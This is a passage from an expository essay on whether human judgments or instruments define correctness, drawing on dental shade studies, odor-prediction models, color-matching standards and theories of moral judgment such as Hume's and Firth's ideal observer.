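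Soliman, Alqahtani and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement and Consistency of Visual and Digital Tooth Shade Selection*, had five experienced dentists and five senior students choose a shade for each third (top, middle and bottom) of an upper front tooth in 40 people, using a guide with 29 tabs. An operator then measured each tooth with a device called the Rayplicker Handy. On average, the dentists' and students' choices were only about 2 ΔE units apart, but both groups differed from the device by 11.9 to 16.2 units, depending on the part of the tooth. Half of observers can see a difference of 1.2 units, and half find a difference of 2.7 acceptable.

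Most of the gap was in lightness. The dentists' choices averaged about 80 on the L* scale, while the device's readings were between 65 and 68. Ten people with normal color vision are unlikely to have repeatedly held a tab against a tooth and missed a difference ten times the smallest one the eye can detect, so they were probably not all badly wrong.

Part of the gap, perhaps most of it, could instead be a disagreement between two instruments. Dentists chose tabs, so the researchers converted each tab to L*, a* and b* using a published table. Other researchers had made that table with a different instrument, which measured a spot one millimeter wide on each tab from a distance, whereas the Rayplicker presses against the tooth and shuts out the room's light. Measuring the tabs with the Rayplicker would have been a good way to check.

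Soliman and colleagues say that they used the device for comparison, not as a standard of true tooth color, and that the differences show disagreement between methods. Elsewhere, however, they write that unaided matching "carries a substantial risk of a color mismatch", which would follow only if the device were right.

The study can measure the precision of the people as a group. An expert's choice was typically about 3 units from the experts' average, and a student's was 3 to 4 units from the students' average. The experts agreed with one another more closely than the students did, but their choices were no closer to the device's. The study cannot measure the device's precision, because the operator took only one image of each tooth.

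Studies differ on how consistently instruments measure tooth shade, though instruments have a reputation for being much more consistent than dentists. Soliman and colleagues cite an earlier clinical study in which three observers agreed on a shade in 26.6% of cases, while repeated spectrophotometer readings agreed in 83.3%. Portero-Ruz, Valor-Priego and colleagues (2026) found less consistency in *Clinical Repeatability and Inter-Method Agreement of VITA Easyshade Advance 4.0*. They measured seven places on the teeth of 35 adults three times with each of two devices, taking the device out of the mouth between readings. Each device gave the same shade all three times in only about half of the cases. One of them, the Easyshade, did so in 77% of cases in the middle of a front tooth and 31% near the gum, where the surface curves and the probe is harder to place.

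This test is strict because a tiny change in the reading can change the label of a tooth whose color lies between two tabs. The two devices also agreed poorly with each other, scoring between 0.05 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When two instruments assign different shades to the same spot, at most one can be right, and Portero-Ruz and colleagues point out that they cannot tell which from their data. Finding out would require an independent reference, such as certified color samples.

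Other researchers choose a device as the reference. Baqleh and Alhouri (2026), in *Clinical Accuracy of an Intraoral Scanner for Tooth Shade Selection*, treated the Easyshade's reading as the correct shade, then scored three dentists and a mouth scanner against it on 48 teeth. The dentists matched its shade exactly in 0% to 44% of cases, depending on the dentist, the type of tooth and the guide. The scanner matched it in 13% to 38%. When only lightness counted and a one-level difference was allowed, nearly everyone scored above 80%. Because the study counts the Easyshade's reading as correct by definition, its results cannot show whether the device is more accurate than a dentist.

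Baqleh and Alhouri ran one small test with a known right answer. To select their observers, they gave ten postgraduate dentists five tabs and asked them to find the identical tabs in a second guide with its labels covered. The best score was four out of five. The same test could be run on a device, and the comparison would be fair because the correct answers would not depend on the dentists' judgments or the device's readings.

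The same problem affects reviews of the field. *Novel Trends in Dental Color Match Using Different Shade Selection Methods* (Hardan, Bourgi and colleagues, 2022) combined thirteen studies and concluded in favor of digital methods, both photographs and spectrophotometers, but its separate results are less uniform. Dentists using tabs chose the wrong shade more often than either kind of device. When the measure was the size of the color difference (ΔE), photographs did better than tabs, but spectrophotometers showed no significant advantage. The reviewers rated most of the clinical studies as having a high risk of bias. ΔE is also calculated from instrument readings, so any study that scores by it uses one kind of instrument to judge a comparison between instruments and people.

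For a crown, the responses that matter are presumably those of people who see it in the mouth in ordinary light. In a direct test, dentists would make some crowns from visual shade choices and others from instrument readings, and observers who don't know which is which would judge whether each one matches. Soliman and colleagues list remade crowns and patient satisfaction among the outcomes they did not measure. The evidence from teeth so far suggests that instruments are sometimes more precise than dentists, but the instruments' trueness is largely unknown.

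### Predicting smells

Smell has no equivalent of the standard observer. Chemists can identify the molecules in a vial, but a molecule's structure doesn't reliably predict its odor. Two molecules with nearly identical structures can smell quite different, and one of them may smell like a third molecule with another structure. The accepted way to find out how a molecule smells is to ask a trained panel.

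Lee, Mayhew and colleagues built a neural network, a type of AI system that learns from examples, to predict the panel's answer (*A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, 2023). They trained it on about 5,000 molecules that flavor and fragrance catalogs describe with words such as "creamy" or "grassy". Given a description of a new molecule's atoms and the bonds between them, the model predicts how well each odor word applies.

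To test it, they chose 400 molecules that were unlike the training examples in structure or smell. At least fifteen trained panelists sniffed each one twice and rated it on 55 odor words. Panelists first had to show some consistency with themselves, but the bar was low. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings had to exceed 0.35, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation. The average of the whole panel was far steadier, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two rounds. This is what the model of bias and noise predicts, and it is why Lee and colleagues took the panel's average as the correct answer. (Researchers have since used a group's average in the same way to score language models on social norms.)

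The researchers dropped 77 molecules, most of them because the smell was too faint or the sample was contaminated. On the remaining 323, the model came closer to the panel's average than the median panelist did for 53% of molecules. An older type of model, trained on the same data, did so for 41%. In its announcement, *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* (2023), the Monell Chemical Senses Center, which ran the panel, wrote that the model predicted the average better "than any single panelist in the study". The 53% figure doesn't support that claim, because it compares the model with the median panelist, and about half of the panelists do better than the median.

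Even against the median panelist, 53% is close to a tie, because with 323 molecules, luck alone could easily move a true 50% up or down by three points. A safer conclusion is that the model was about as accurate as a typical trained panelist. This is still remarkable, since the panelists could smell the samples and the model had only a structural formula. Its accuracy varied with the type of smell. It did well on garlic and fishy odors, which have clear chemical causes in sulfur compounds and amines. It did worst on musk, which at least five different families of molecule share, and musk was the only one of the 55 words for which the model fell outside the range of the human raters.

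Some of the disagreements between the model and the panel came from impure samples. Chemical samples are rarely pure, and a trace of something pungent can hide the smell of the intended molecule. Lee and colleagues checked 50 samples by separating each into its components and having people sniff these one at a time. Contaminants alone caused the odor in 15 samples and made a major contribution in another 5. The intended molecule alone caused it in only 11. The researchers had picked many of these samples because the panel disagreed with the model or the panelists disagreed with one another, so the rate of major contamination was probably lower in the full set, where they estimate it at about 31.5%.

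The panel described one compound as buttery, sweet and dairy-like, but the smell came from an impurity, the well-known buttery substance diacetyl. Jane Parker, the flavor chemist whose team did the checking, said in the Monell Center's announcement that a buttery impurity explained why the panel and the model had described one sample differently.

The vial did smell of butter, and the panelists were the best authority on that. If they made a mistake, it was about which substance they were smelling, which is a matter of chemistry. In terms of the biconditional, the panel's judgment and the model's prediction were about a different *x*. A prediction can therefore give investigators a reason to recheck even a unanimous human judgment, but people settled this case by smelling the separated components.

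Contamination is not a general excuse for the model's errors. Lee and colleagues estimated how removing the contaminants from the 50 samples would change the model's score. It would improve in 6 cases, get worse in 6 and stay about the same in 21, and they could not tell in the other 17. In one example, the panel and the model both described a sample as piney and floral, but the piney smell came from an impurity and the intended molecule was only floral. The model agreed with the panel but was wrong about the molecule, possibly because the catalogs it learned from had also described impure samples.

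Most everyday smells are mixtures of dozens or hundreds of molecules. *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict how different two mixtures smell. Twenty-six teams used 507 pairs of mixtures that people had already compared. The organizers then averaged the predictions of six of the best models. On 46 pairs that the teams had not seen, the averaged predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.57, higher than any single model's predictions did. Averaging helps models, as it helps people, when their errors are not all alike, because the errors then partly cancel.

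A second version, which used only features based on odor words, such as how "fruity" or "nutty" each ingredient was likely to smell, did better still. Its correlation was 0.61 on the same pairs and 0.54 on 50 new pairs. A version with the chemical measurements and no odor words did much worse. The second version's accuracy therefore depended on earlier predictions of how people would describe single molecules, much as a color instrument depends on the standard observer's table.

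For the new set, the organizers also had people rate every pair in two separate sessions. The average ratings from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.74, and no model reached that level. The group's average ratings in the first session therefore predicted those in the second better than any model did. Satarifard and colleagues did not test the models against individual raters, who would have been less consistent than the group.

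Unlike the fixed bias in the simple example, the models' errors varied with how similar the mixtures were. Their predictions fell too close to the middle of the scale, so they overestimated the difference between very similar mixtures and underestimated it between very different ones. Most of the training pairs were in the middle of the scale, with few at either end. A perfumer who wants to know whether a cheaper blend will pass for the original would be using the models on a very similar pair, the kind for which they had little training data.

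## Disagreement among normal observers and revision of the color standard

In the carpet-yarn test, a colorist who disagreed with the majority counted as wrong. That is fair if the colorist is tired or working under a bad lamp, but harder to justify if the colorist is rested, has good light and passes every color-vision test. Even such observers see some colors differently from one another, so when one observer's judgment differs from an instrument's reading, it is not obvious which is wrong, or whether either is.

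### Matches that fail for some people

Two lights with different spectra can match for the standard observer and look different to someone else, an effect that color scientists call *observer metamerism*. This happens because people differ in how yellow the lens is, how much yellow pigment covers the center of the retina, how much light-sensitive pigment the cones contain, and which wavelengths the cones respond to best. In *Cone spectral sensitivities, colour matching functions and individual differences*, Stockman shows data from fifteen color-blind people who lack green-sensitive cones. All fifteen had the same genes for the red-sensitive pigment, yet their sensitivity to short wavelengths varied, which Stockman attributes to the yellow pigments in the lens and retina.

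A yellow lens can break a color match. According to the standard observer's z̄ column, 100 units of power at 440 nm affect the blue-sensitive cones about as much as 136 units at 470 nm. Suppose an older man's lens lets through 20% less light than the standard observer's at 440 nm and 10% less at 470 nm (both percentages are invented). The 440 nm light now has 80% of its standard effect and the 470 nm light has 90%, so the 470 nm light looks bluer to him. He has to turn up the 440 nm light by 12.5% to restore the match, and then the lights no longer match for a younger colleague.

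People with normal color vision disagree more about colors made from narrow bands of wavelengths. The effect of a narrow band depends on a person's sensitivity at practically one wavelength, whereas a broad spectrum averages a person's peculiarities over many. Korchagin, Lobarev and colleagues (2026), in *An acousto-optic colorimeter for color psychophysics*, simulated how 151 people with normal color vision would see colors mixed from up to four narrow bands of laser light. Many different mixtures give the same color for the standard observer. With bands chosen to allow the finest adjustment, the simulated observers saw colors that were on average 1.9 to 4.9 CIEDE2000 units from the intended one, depending on the color. With bands chosen to minimize disagreement, the range fell to 0.6 to 1.9. The simulation probably understates real differences, because its model limits how unusual a person's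 eyes can be.

In *Reducing the CIE colorimetric matching failure on wide color gamut displays* (Ko, Kwak and colleagues, 2023), eight observers adjusted the white of a laser projector until it matched the white of an LCD screen. By the CIE's calculation, the whites they judged equal were 18.5 CIEDE2000 units apart, though this number is a rough guide because CIEDE2000 suits only much smaller differences. The individual matches were on average only 4.4 units from the group's average match, so most of the discrepancy was common to all the observers. If the projector and the screen had been set to equal CIE values, all eight would have seen the projector as greener.

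With two ordinary LCD screens, by contrast, people's matches were about 3.2 units from both the calculated match and their own group's average. The calculation was therefore roughly right for the group but off for many of the people in it.

One remedy for differences between people is to give each person their own table of color-matching functions. *An Experiment to Evaluate Observer Metamerism on Displays* (2024) measured these functions for ten people and used them to predict matches across six displays. It reports an average error of 2.7 units for the personal functions and 5.1 for the best of the CIE's tables. A personal table would suit a film editor who works alone, but a buyer and a seller of paint need a table they can share.

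Differences between people hardly show in some kinds of work. *Effect of observer metamerism on colour matching of display and surface colours* (2008) examined matches between a computer screen and a separate colored object. Except for neutral colors, different people's matches covered almost the same range as one person's repeated matches. In the earlier model's terms, noise was large enough to hide personal bias.

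According to the ISO/CIE standard, equal tristimulus values indicate a match for "an observer for whom the colour-matching functions apply". The functions in the table do not fit the older man with the yellow lens, so the standard gives no reason to call his match a mistake.

### A match and an appearance

ISO/CIE adds that the observer must view both colors in the same conditions. Equal tristimulus values predict that two things will look the same, but not how they will look, which also depends on the light the eye has adapted to. *The relativity of color perception* (2025) discusses comparisons made with a haploscope, a device that gives each eye its own view. One eye adapts to a daylight-like light and the other to a different light, such as that of a tungsten lamp. Tungsten light has the same tristimulus values for both eyes, but it looks colorless to the eye that has adapted to it and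 has a definite tint to the other, between 4 and 8 on a scale of color strength that starts at 0 for gray.

Two people could therefore agree about every match and still disagree about how the matching lights look. For instance, both might find two greens identical, while one sees them as bluish and the other sees no blue in them.

### The spread of pure green

Vision scientists test this kind of disagreement with the *unique hues*, the pure red, yellow, green and blue that seem to contain no trace of any other hue. Pure green, for example, looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Kuehni (2004) compared ten experiments with nearly 600 observers and found a surprisingly large range for pure green. In *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, Hansen (2016) uses Kuehni's figures to report that people with normal vision have chosen wavelengths from 490 to 555 nm as pure green, 458 to 495 nm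 as pure blue and 544 to 594 nm as pure yellow. The green range overlaps the other two, so a light that looks pure green to one person can look pure blue or pure yellow to another.

Hansen also gives the results of a 1968 experiment by Leo Hurvich and colleagues with fifty observers:

| Wavelength chosen as pure green (nm) | Observers |
|---|---|
| 490 | 5 |
| 500 | 11 |
| 503 | 15 |
| 507 | 12 |
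| 513 | 5 |
| 517 | 2 |

These results are a problem for the biconditional because an exact hue may have no single response that defines it. The biconditional works for a red tomato because nearly everyone with normal vision agrees that it looks red, but each wavelength in the table was chosen as pure green by less than a third of the observers. If pure green has to look pure green to everyone with normal vision, or even to most of them, then perhaps nothing is pure green. People may also accept a light a nanometer or two from their choice, which would weaken this result slightly. The average choice is about 504 nm, but using it would add a rule to the biconditional.

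### Whether anyone is right about pure green

Jonathan Cohen, in *Color Relationalism*, holds that colors consist in relations to perceiving subjects and their circumstances. He compares having a color to being a teacher, which requires having students. A review of his book *The Red and the Real* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a chip that looks pure green to John and blue-green to Jane because their visual systems differ from birth. There is no apparent reason to side with either of them, and Cohen finds it implausible that both are wrong. He concludes that both are right, since the chip is pure green for John and blue-green for Jane. Others hold that both are wrong because nothing outside the mind is colored, and Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, think this may be the most popular opinion among color scientists.

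The philosopher Mario Gómez-Torrente, whose objections Hansen reports, thinks this theory gets ordinary statements wrong. Because it treats the color as a relation to the speaker's eyes, it implies that a light would no longer be pure green if his own eyes changed slightly, which sounds false to him. A relationalist could reply that people also used to think of motion as something a body simply has, and that physics showed it to be relative to a frame of reference.

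If relationalism is true, a colorimeter can be right about the chip's color for the standard observer without contradicting Jane. Her lasting difference from the average, which the earlier model counted as bias, is then not an error. Noise can still lead her into error, since she may call the chip blue-green in the morning and pure green in the afternoon when neither her eyes nor the light has changed.

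Byrne and Hilbert, along with Michael Tye, accept that at most one of two conflicting judgments is correct, even if nobody can discover which. Tye's explanation for this ignorance is that human color vision did not evolve to be precise enough to pick out the pure hues. *Tye's Missing Shade of Blue* rejects this explanation and concludes that someone who believes in objective colors should deny that pure hues exist.

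Cohen, Hardin and McLaughlin (2007), in *The Truth about "The Truth about True Blue"*, respond to Tye with a surface that looks pure blue to one normal observer and greenish to another. They argue that it is hard for Tye to explain what could *make* one of them right. Better equipment would not help, because a spectrophotometer can measure everything about the light without showing which wavelength is free of blue. If there is still a hidden fact about which wavelength that is, a colorimeter set to classify 504 nm as pure green could be wrong, as could all fifty of Hurvich's observers, and no experiment would reveal the error.

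In *Color for Philosophers*, C. L. Hardin argues that people choose their normal observers and standard conditions to suit a purpose, and that without such a choice there is no exact fact about which light is pure green. A sign painter and a vision scientist could reasonably choose differently. If Hardin is right, a colorimeter can be wrong when it classes a ripe tomato as green, but whether it classes 500 or 507 nm as pure green is a matter of convention, like the boundary between a medium and a large shirt.

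Gómez-Torrente proposes that "green" works like "hot". Two people can disagree about whether a bath at 35 °C is hot because they set the threshold at different temperatures, though the temperature itself is objective. Hansen objects that people agree on which of two baths is hotter but may not agree on which of two lights is greener. Two people who both choose 500 nm as pure green may still disagree about whether 490 nm or 510 nm is greener. Nobody had tested this directly, but Hansen expected such disagreement based on Kuehni's data.

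Hansen eventually defends a revised version of the proposal, in which being green has two objective dimensions, green rather than blue and green rather than yellow, and people weight them differently. He compares this to asking whether the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar (2.18 m, 102 kg) is bigger than the wrestler Hulk Hogan (2.01 m, 137 kg). The answer depends on how much height counts relative to weight. A color-difference formula has to use one set of weightings for everybody, and Hansen sees no more reason to call an average set correct than to call the average pure green correct.

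Whichever philosopher is right, an instrument doesn't need that kind of correctness to predict people's choices. Of the fifty observers, 38 chose a light within 4 nm of the 504 nm average. Someone guessing which light a stranger will call pure green would usually do better with that average than with their own eyes.

### How human data corrected the table

The discrepancy between the LCD screen and the laser projector is different because the observers disagreed with the table in the same direction. When careful observers agree with one another but not with the table, the table is more likely to be wrong. This has happened several times since 1931.

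The oldest fault comes from the brightness table, V(λ), which the CIE adopted in 1924. Wright's and Guild's experiments gave the proportions of the primaries in each match but not the physical power of the lights, so the CIE used V(λ) to fill the gap. *Impact of Color-Matching Primaries on Observer Matching* (2021) explains that the short-wavelength part of V(λ) came from the least sensitive, and least plausible, of the measurements then available. The resulting error affects all three columns of the 1931 standard observer. It matters most for lights with a lot of power in a narrow blue band, which include some white LEDs. Deane Judd published a correction in 1951, and J. J. Vos revised it in 1978. Vision scientists often use the revised version, but the CIE never made it a standard.

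A second limitation was the size of the field. Wright's and Guild's observers looked at a patch two degrees across, but a painted wall fills far more of the view. The yellow pigment is densest at the center of the retina, so a match made there can fail over a larger area. W. S. Stiles and J. M. Burch measured 49 people with a ten-degree field, about the width of a palm at half a meter, and published the results in 1959. The CIE combined their data with N. I. Speranskaya's to produce a second standard observer in 1964. Rods, the cells for dim light, probably affected Speranskaya's results, which is a weakness in the 1964 table.

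In 2006 the CIE published tables of the cones' sensitivities, and in 2015 it added a version in X, Y and Z form. LED professional's *Application of CIE 2015 Cone-Fundamental-Based CIE Colorimetry* (2017) explains the method. Researchers started from Stiles and Burch's matches and calculated the sensitivity of each type of cone. They then mathematically removed the effects of the lens and the yellow pigment to find the sensitivities of the light-sensitive pigments alone. Adding these effects back in different amounts gives a table for a smaller field or an older observer. The method uses a good deal of physiology, but its main data are still matches that 49 people made by eye.

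The newer tables have done better in some tests but not all. In *Impact of Color-Matching Primaries on Observer Matching*, 54 people matched a gray card with mixtures of three narrowband lights. Their matches differed substantially from the calculated ones, especially when the mixture included a violet light at 404 nm and the calculation used the 1931 table. The field was ten degrees across, which put that table at a disadvantage. Age affected the matches, but gender, ethnicity and eye color had no significant effect. In the 2024 experiment with six displays, the 2006 table for large fields did best of the CIE's tables. But in Ko and colleagues' tests, the 1964 table did better on average than the 2006 table for small fields, perhaps because most of their screens filled much more than two degrees.

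Ko and colleagues calculated the 18.5-unit discrepancy using the 1964 table, so the 1964 revision had not solved the problem. They derived a new set of cone functions from 757 of their observers' matches, and it predicted the matches better than any of the CIE tables they tried. That was partly because they tested the functions on the data they had fitted them to. They also had only nine observers, with an average age of 28, and a table fitted to young eyes may not suit older ones.

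Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove with any table, because the calculation assumes that matches add up. If this additivity fails, no single table can predict every match, even for one person. Stiles found substantial failures of additivity in a third of his observers, and in a 1969 study only a quarter of observers showed almost perfect additivity for every color tested. Later experiments with a small, fairly dim field found that additivity held well. *Impact of Color-Matching Primaries on Observer Matching* describes the question as open.

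The CIE is still collecting evidence, and its 1931 and 1964 observers remain the international standard. However, the catalog entry for ISO/CIE (2019) lists the standard as "to be revised", a stage that began in October 2024. A CIE committee chaired by Stockman is responsible for testing and refining the cone-based tables. In *A roadmap toward basing CIE colorimetry on cone fundamentals*, Whitehead, Andersen and colleagues (2024) propose rebuilding the whole system on those tables and planning a global study of how cone sensitivities vary.

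One customer's disagreement with a colorimeter is not enough to show that the instrument is wrong. Evidence against the table has to come from matches by several people under controlled conditions, with checks on the people as well as the equipment. Ko and colleagues screened their observers for color blindness and trained them in the task. They also asked six observers to match white using the same LCD display for both colors. Those matches were off by about one unit, so errors in matching could not explain a discrepancy of 18.5. An instrument can correct an individual because it is based on many people's careful judgments, and more judgments of that kind can justify revising it.

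### Color compared with shape

People's judgments have more authority over a color instrument than over a ruler, and Crispin Wright's comparison of color and shape, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, helps to show why. Someone might object that this gives people too much authority. Nobody revises a ruler because a tile looks crooked, so perhaps a good enough color instrument should overrule everyone's eyes too.

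Wright asks whether the best visual judgments could determine that something is pear-shaped, as they arguably determine that it is red. One difficulty is that a person usually has to look at an object from several sides to judge its shape. This assumes that the shape stays the same in the meantime, so there must already be a fact about the shape before the judgment is complete. Wright suggests that several people could look from different sides at once. But a more serious problem is that shape is "answerable to a variety of considerations besides visual appearance". For example, a square has four equal sides and four right angles, which people can measure, and they would accept a careful measurement over a careful look if the two disagreed.

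Color scientists have no tool that can show that every observer has misjudged a color match, as a carpenter's square can show that everyone has misjudged a corner. Equal tristimulus values indicate a color match only because they predict what people see. So when every observer saw the laser projector as greener than the LCD screen, the researchers set about changing the calculation.

Long reliance on instruments could conceivably change this, as it did for temperature. People can judge heat by touch, but anyone who insists that a bath at 35 °C is hotter than one at 40 °C is now mistaken. The thermometer could replace touch as the standard because temperature has many effects that do not involve the skin. It determines when ice melts and how far a gas expands, and these effects agree with one another.

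Color has no such independent support. A spectrophotometer measures something physical, but reflectance alone gives no reason to group Zinka the canary with her photograph. Even a blind carpenter needs right angles, but someone with no interest in human vision would have no use for the standard observer's three curves.

People can still agree to treat an instrument's reading as final. A contract might accept any batch of paint with a ΔE below 1.0, calculated for the 1931 observer in standard daylight. A batch that measures 0.8 then satisfies the contract even if everyone in the room can see that it doesn't match. The 1931 table has lasted for 95 years with a known fault, presumably because companies value numbers that they can compare with old ones. If everybody came to use "green" according to the instrument's reading, even when all normal observers disagreed with it, "green" would name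 a property much more like shape. It seems more natural to say that the word's meaning would have changed than that the color's nature would have, since things would still look green and people would want a word for that. The screen industry does not seem to be moving this way. Three of the five people who wrote the study of mismatched displays worked for Samsung Electronics, which could instead have told its customers that the screens matched because the numbers were equal.

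## Which human responses could fix moral correctness

A buyer and a seller of paint can settle a dispute by agreeing on the observer, the light and the limit on ΔE. Anyone who builds or tests a moral instrument has to make a similar choice, but no commission has published a standard for morality. At least four things could count as the correct answer to a moral question.

- The *current average* is the average response that people in some population give now.
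- The *good-conditions response* is the one they would give if they were rested, attentive, impartial and correctly informed.
- The *fully reflective response* is the one they would give after following every relevant argument as far as it goes and examining their own values too.
- *Response-independent correctness* is a moral fact that no human response fixes.

The good-conditions response and the fully reflective response are both idealized, but the second allows more of the person to change. Good conditions, such as a night's sleep and a corrected misunderstanding, don't change her values, whereas full reflection might lead her to give some of them up.

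### One lie, four targets

Suppose Omar has written a novel and asks his friend Dana for her honest opinion. He says he will spend his savings on printing it if she likes it. Dana found it dull, but she sees how nervous he is and tells him she loved it. Researchers ask people to rate how wrong the lie was, from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong). The ratings that follow are invented.

In an ordinary online survey, the average is 3.0 because many people skim the story and take the lie for a harmless white lie. When the same people are rested and read carefully, they notice the savings, and the average rises to 6.0. After full reflection, it falls to 4.5 because some of them come to think that Omar was really asking for encouragement and that a grown man is responsible for his own money. Suppose there is also a moral fact that doesn't depend on anyone's response, and that it places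 the lie at 8.0.

A language model rates the lie at 3.2. Lena, a survey respondent who read the story carefully, rates the lie at 6.0.

| Target | Correct rating | Model's error | Lena's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current average | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Good-conditions response | 6.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Fully reflective response | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Response-independent correctness | 8.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

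The model is much more accurate than Lena about the current average and much less accurate about what people would say in good conditions. So a claim that it judges better than people is incomplete unless we specify the target. The question "How would most people rate this?" specifies the current average, but "Was this wrong?" leaves the target open.

The invented ratings rise and then fall, and real ones might do the same. As conditions improve, people's judgments may not move steadily toward the view they would reach after full reflection, so a developer who retrains the model to match rested and attentive people could make it worse at predicting that view.

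### Hume on vice and on good judges

Hume compared vice to color nearly three centuries ago. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder from every side. He argues that one finds motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until one looks inward and finds "a sentiment of disapprobation". He concludes that vice and virtue are like sounds, colors, heat and cold, which the science of his day treated as perceptions in the mind.

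In one argument, Hume describes a sapling that grows from an oak's seed until it overtops and kills the oak. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer does to the parent he kills, yet nobody thinks the sapling wicked, so Hume infers that wickedness cannot consist in such relations. The obvious objection is that the murderer chose to kill. Hume answers that the choice only causes the act and leaves the relation unchanged. This is not very convincing, because a son who kills his father by accident is not a murderer.

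On a literal reading, Hume makes the speaker's own feeling the standard, since he thinks that calling an act vicious means reporting a feeling of blame that arises from one's own nature. But he counts a feeling as moral only if it arises from considering a character in general, setting aside our own interests. We can respect an enemy's good qualities even though they harm us, and a person with a fine ear can admit that an enemy sings well. By this test, a rival who is delighted to see Omar waste his savings is not morally approving of Dana's lie.

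Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, says more about what makes a good judge, though of art rather than conduct. He again starts from color, saying that a thing's true color is the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye, and that a man with jaundice would not expect to decide what it is. For art, Hume's standard is the "joint verdict" of critics who have good sense, delicacy of feeling, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

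Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the two men would have been just as good at tasting if nobody had emptied the barrel, but the bystanders would have been harder to convince. He thinks that whether a critic has the five traits is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence.

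Hume accepts that even good critics will sometimes disagree without either being at fault, because they differ in temperament and in the customs of their age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can rank these preferences. Hume is much less tolerant of moral differences. He can excuse an old poem for showing princesses fetching water, but not for describing vicious conduct without blame, and he thinks a man confident of his moral standard has no reason to change it to suit a poet. His true judges of taste are therefore an imperfect model for judges of conduct, who would have less room to disagree.

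The same essay gives a reason to distrust general questions as a measure of moral agreement. Writers of every nation praise truthfulness, but Hume points out that this is partly because words for virtues already express praise. Homer's Ulysses enjoys lying and often lies for no advantage, while in the French writer Fénelon's version of the story, Ulysses's son puts himself in great danger rather than depart from the truth. Homer and Fénelon could both have said that honesty is a virtue, so a language model that says so shows very little about whether it agrees with people until it judges particular lies.

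### Firth's ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, the philosopher Roderick Firth (1952) used the idea of a good judge to define wrongness. On his analysis, calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. His observer has six traits.

- It is *omniscient* about non-ethical facts, so it knows what the printing will cost Omar and how many copies he will sell. Firth leaves out ethical facts because an observer who already knew which acts were wrong could not help to define wrongness.
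- It is *omnipercipient*, meaning that it can imagine everything as vividly as if it were present, including how the truth would feel to Omar.
- It is *disinterested*, with nothing to gain or lose from the outcome.
- It is *dispassionate*, so anger at Dana or fondness for her does not sway it.
- It is *consistent*, and reacts in the same way to cases that are alike.
- It is otherwise *normal*, much like an ordinary human being.

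The philosopher Jason Kawall emphasizes that, in theories of this kind, the observer's approval would make an act right rather than detecting a rightness that was already there. Euthyphro needed the explanation to run in this same direction.

No person could have the first two traits. Firth wrote that any plausible description of his observer would be "a partial description of God". Even an actual person's fully reflective response would therefore fall short of his standard. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that such a being is too far removed from human feelings. It is unclear how anyone could know what it would approve of, or why its approval should matter to us.

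Ben-Moshe prefers the impartial spectator of Adam Smith, the economist and moral philosopher, because people can construct this judge from ordinary experience. They first learn to see themselves as others see them. They then notice that real onlookers are often misinformed or have something at stake, and imagine a bystander who is well informed and has no stake. This bystander's response is close to what this report calls the good-conditions response.

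It still matters who is imagining the spectator. Ben-Moshe distinguishes a spectator who applies one society's standards fairly from a universal spectator who can judge the standards themselves. In a slaveholding society, the local spectator might fairly weigh the interests of "all concerned" but count only slaveholders among them, whereas the universal spectator counts everyone the act affects. Adam Smith allowed for local variation in lesser matters, such as manners. A degree of politeness that would win esteem in Russia, for example, would seem barbarous at the French court.

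The definition of good conditions is incomplete unless it says whose interests an impartial person must consider. Otherwise, a model could very accurately predict the responses of rested, attentive and well-informed slaveholders, each of them fair by the standards of the time, and rate slavery as acceptable. Whose interests count is much harder to agree on than the background for comparing two paint samples.

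### Valuing and full reflection

David Lewis's contribution to the 1989 symposium by Smith and colleagues opens with a formula much like the biconditional for color: a thing is a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. Lewis then has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

Lewis holds that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes desires to smoke but does not value smoking. Lewis's ideal condition is full imaginative acquaintance, which means imagining vividly and thoroughly what it would be like if the thing were so. To judge whether kind lies between friends are a value, someone would have to imagine years of such a friendship, including the pleasure of hearing praise and the growing suspicion that none of it is sincere. Lewis demands less than Firth, who requires the person to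 know everything and have no stake in the matter.

"We" could mean all of humanity, or only the speaker and people with dispositions like hers. Lewis did not assume that everyone would end up valuing the same things.

His formula is also about value in general. Michael Smith, another contributor to the symposium by Smith and colleagues, notes that his own theory is about moral rightness, and that such a theory would have to be derived from a theory of value together with other things. Even if we would all value honesty between friends, it would not follow that Dana's lie was wrong, because we would presumably value kindness too.

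Michael Smith's own theory comes closest to the fully reflective response. According to Smith (2009), to judge something desirable in certain circumstances is to believe that one would want it in those circumstances if one were fully rational, meaning beyond all criticism from the point of view of reason. Jaffro discusses a problem that shows why we should not simply copy what a fully rational person would do.

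A fully rational Dana might be able to tell Omar the truth so tactfully that he thanked her. The actual Dana is clumsy and knows that she would hurt him badly. Smith answers that what matters in such cases is what the fully rational self would want the actual, limited self to do. The rational Dana might want the actual Dana to say that she is a poor judge of novels and suggest another reader. Jaffro objects that the ideal self would then often recommend caution rather than morality, and that people in the same outward situation would have different reasons unless their degree of rationality counts as part of the situation.

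A language model could easily confuse the two questions. If a tester asks what a fully reflective person would do in Dana's place, "tell him the truth" may be a correct answer but bad advice for Dana.

### Correctness from a person's own standpoint

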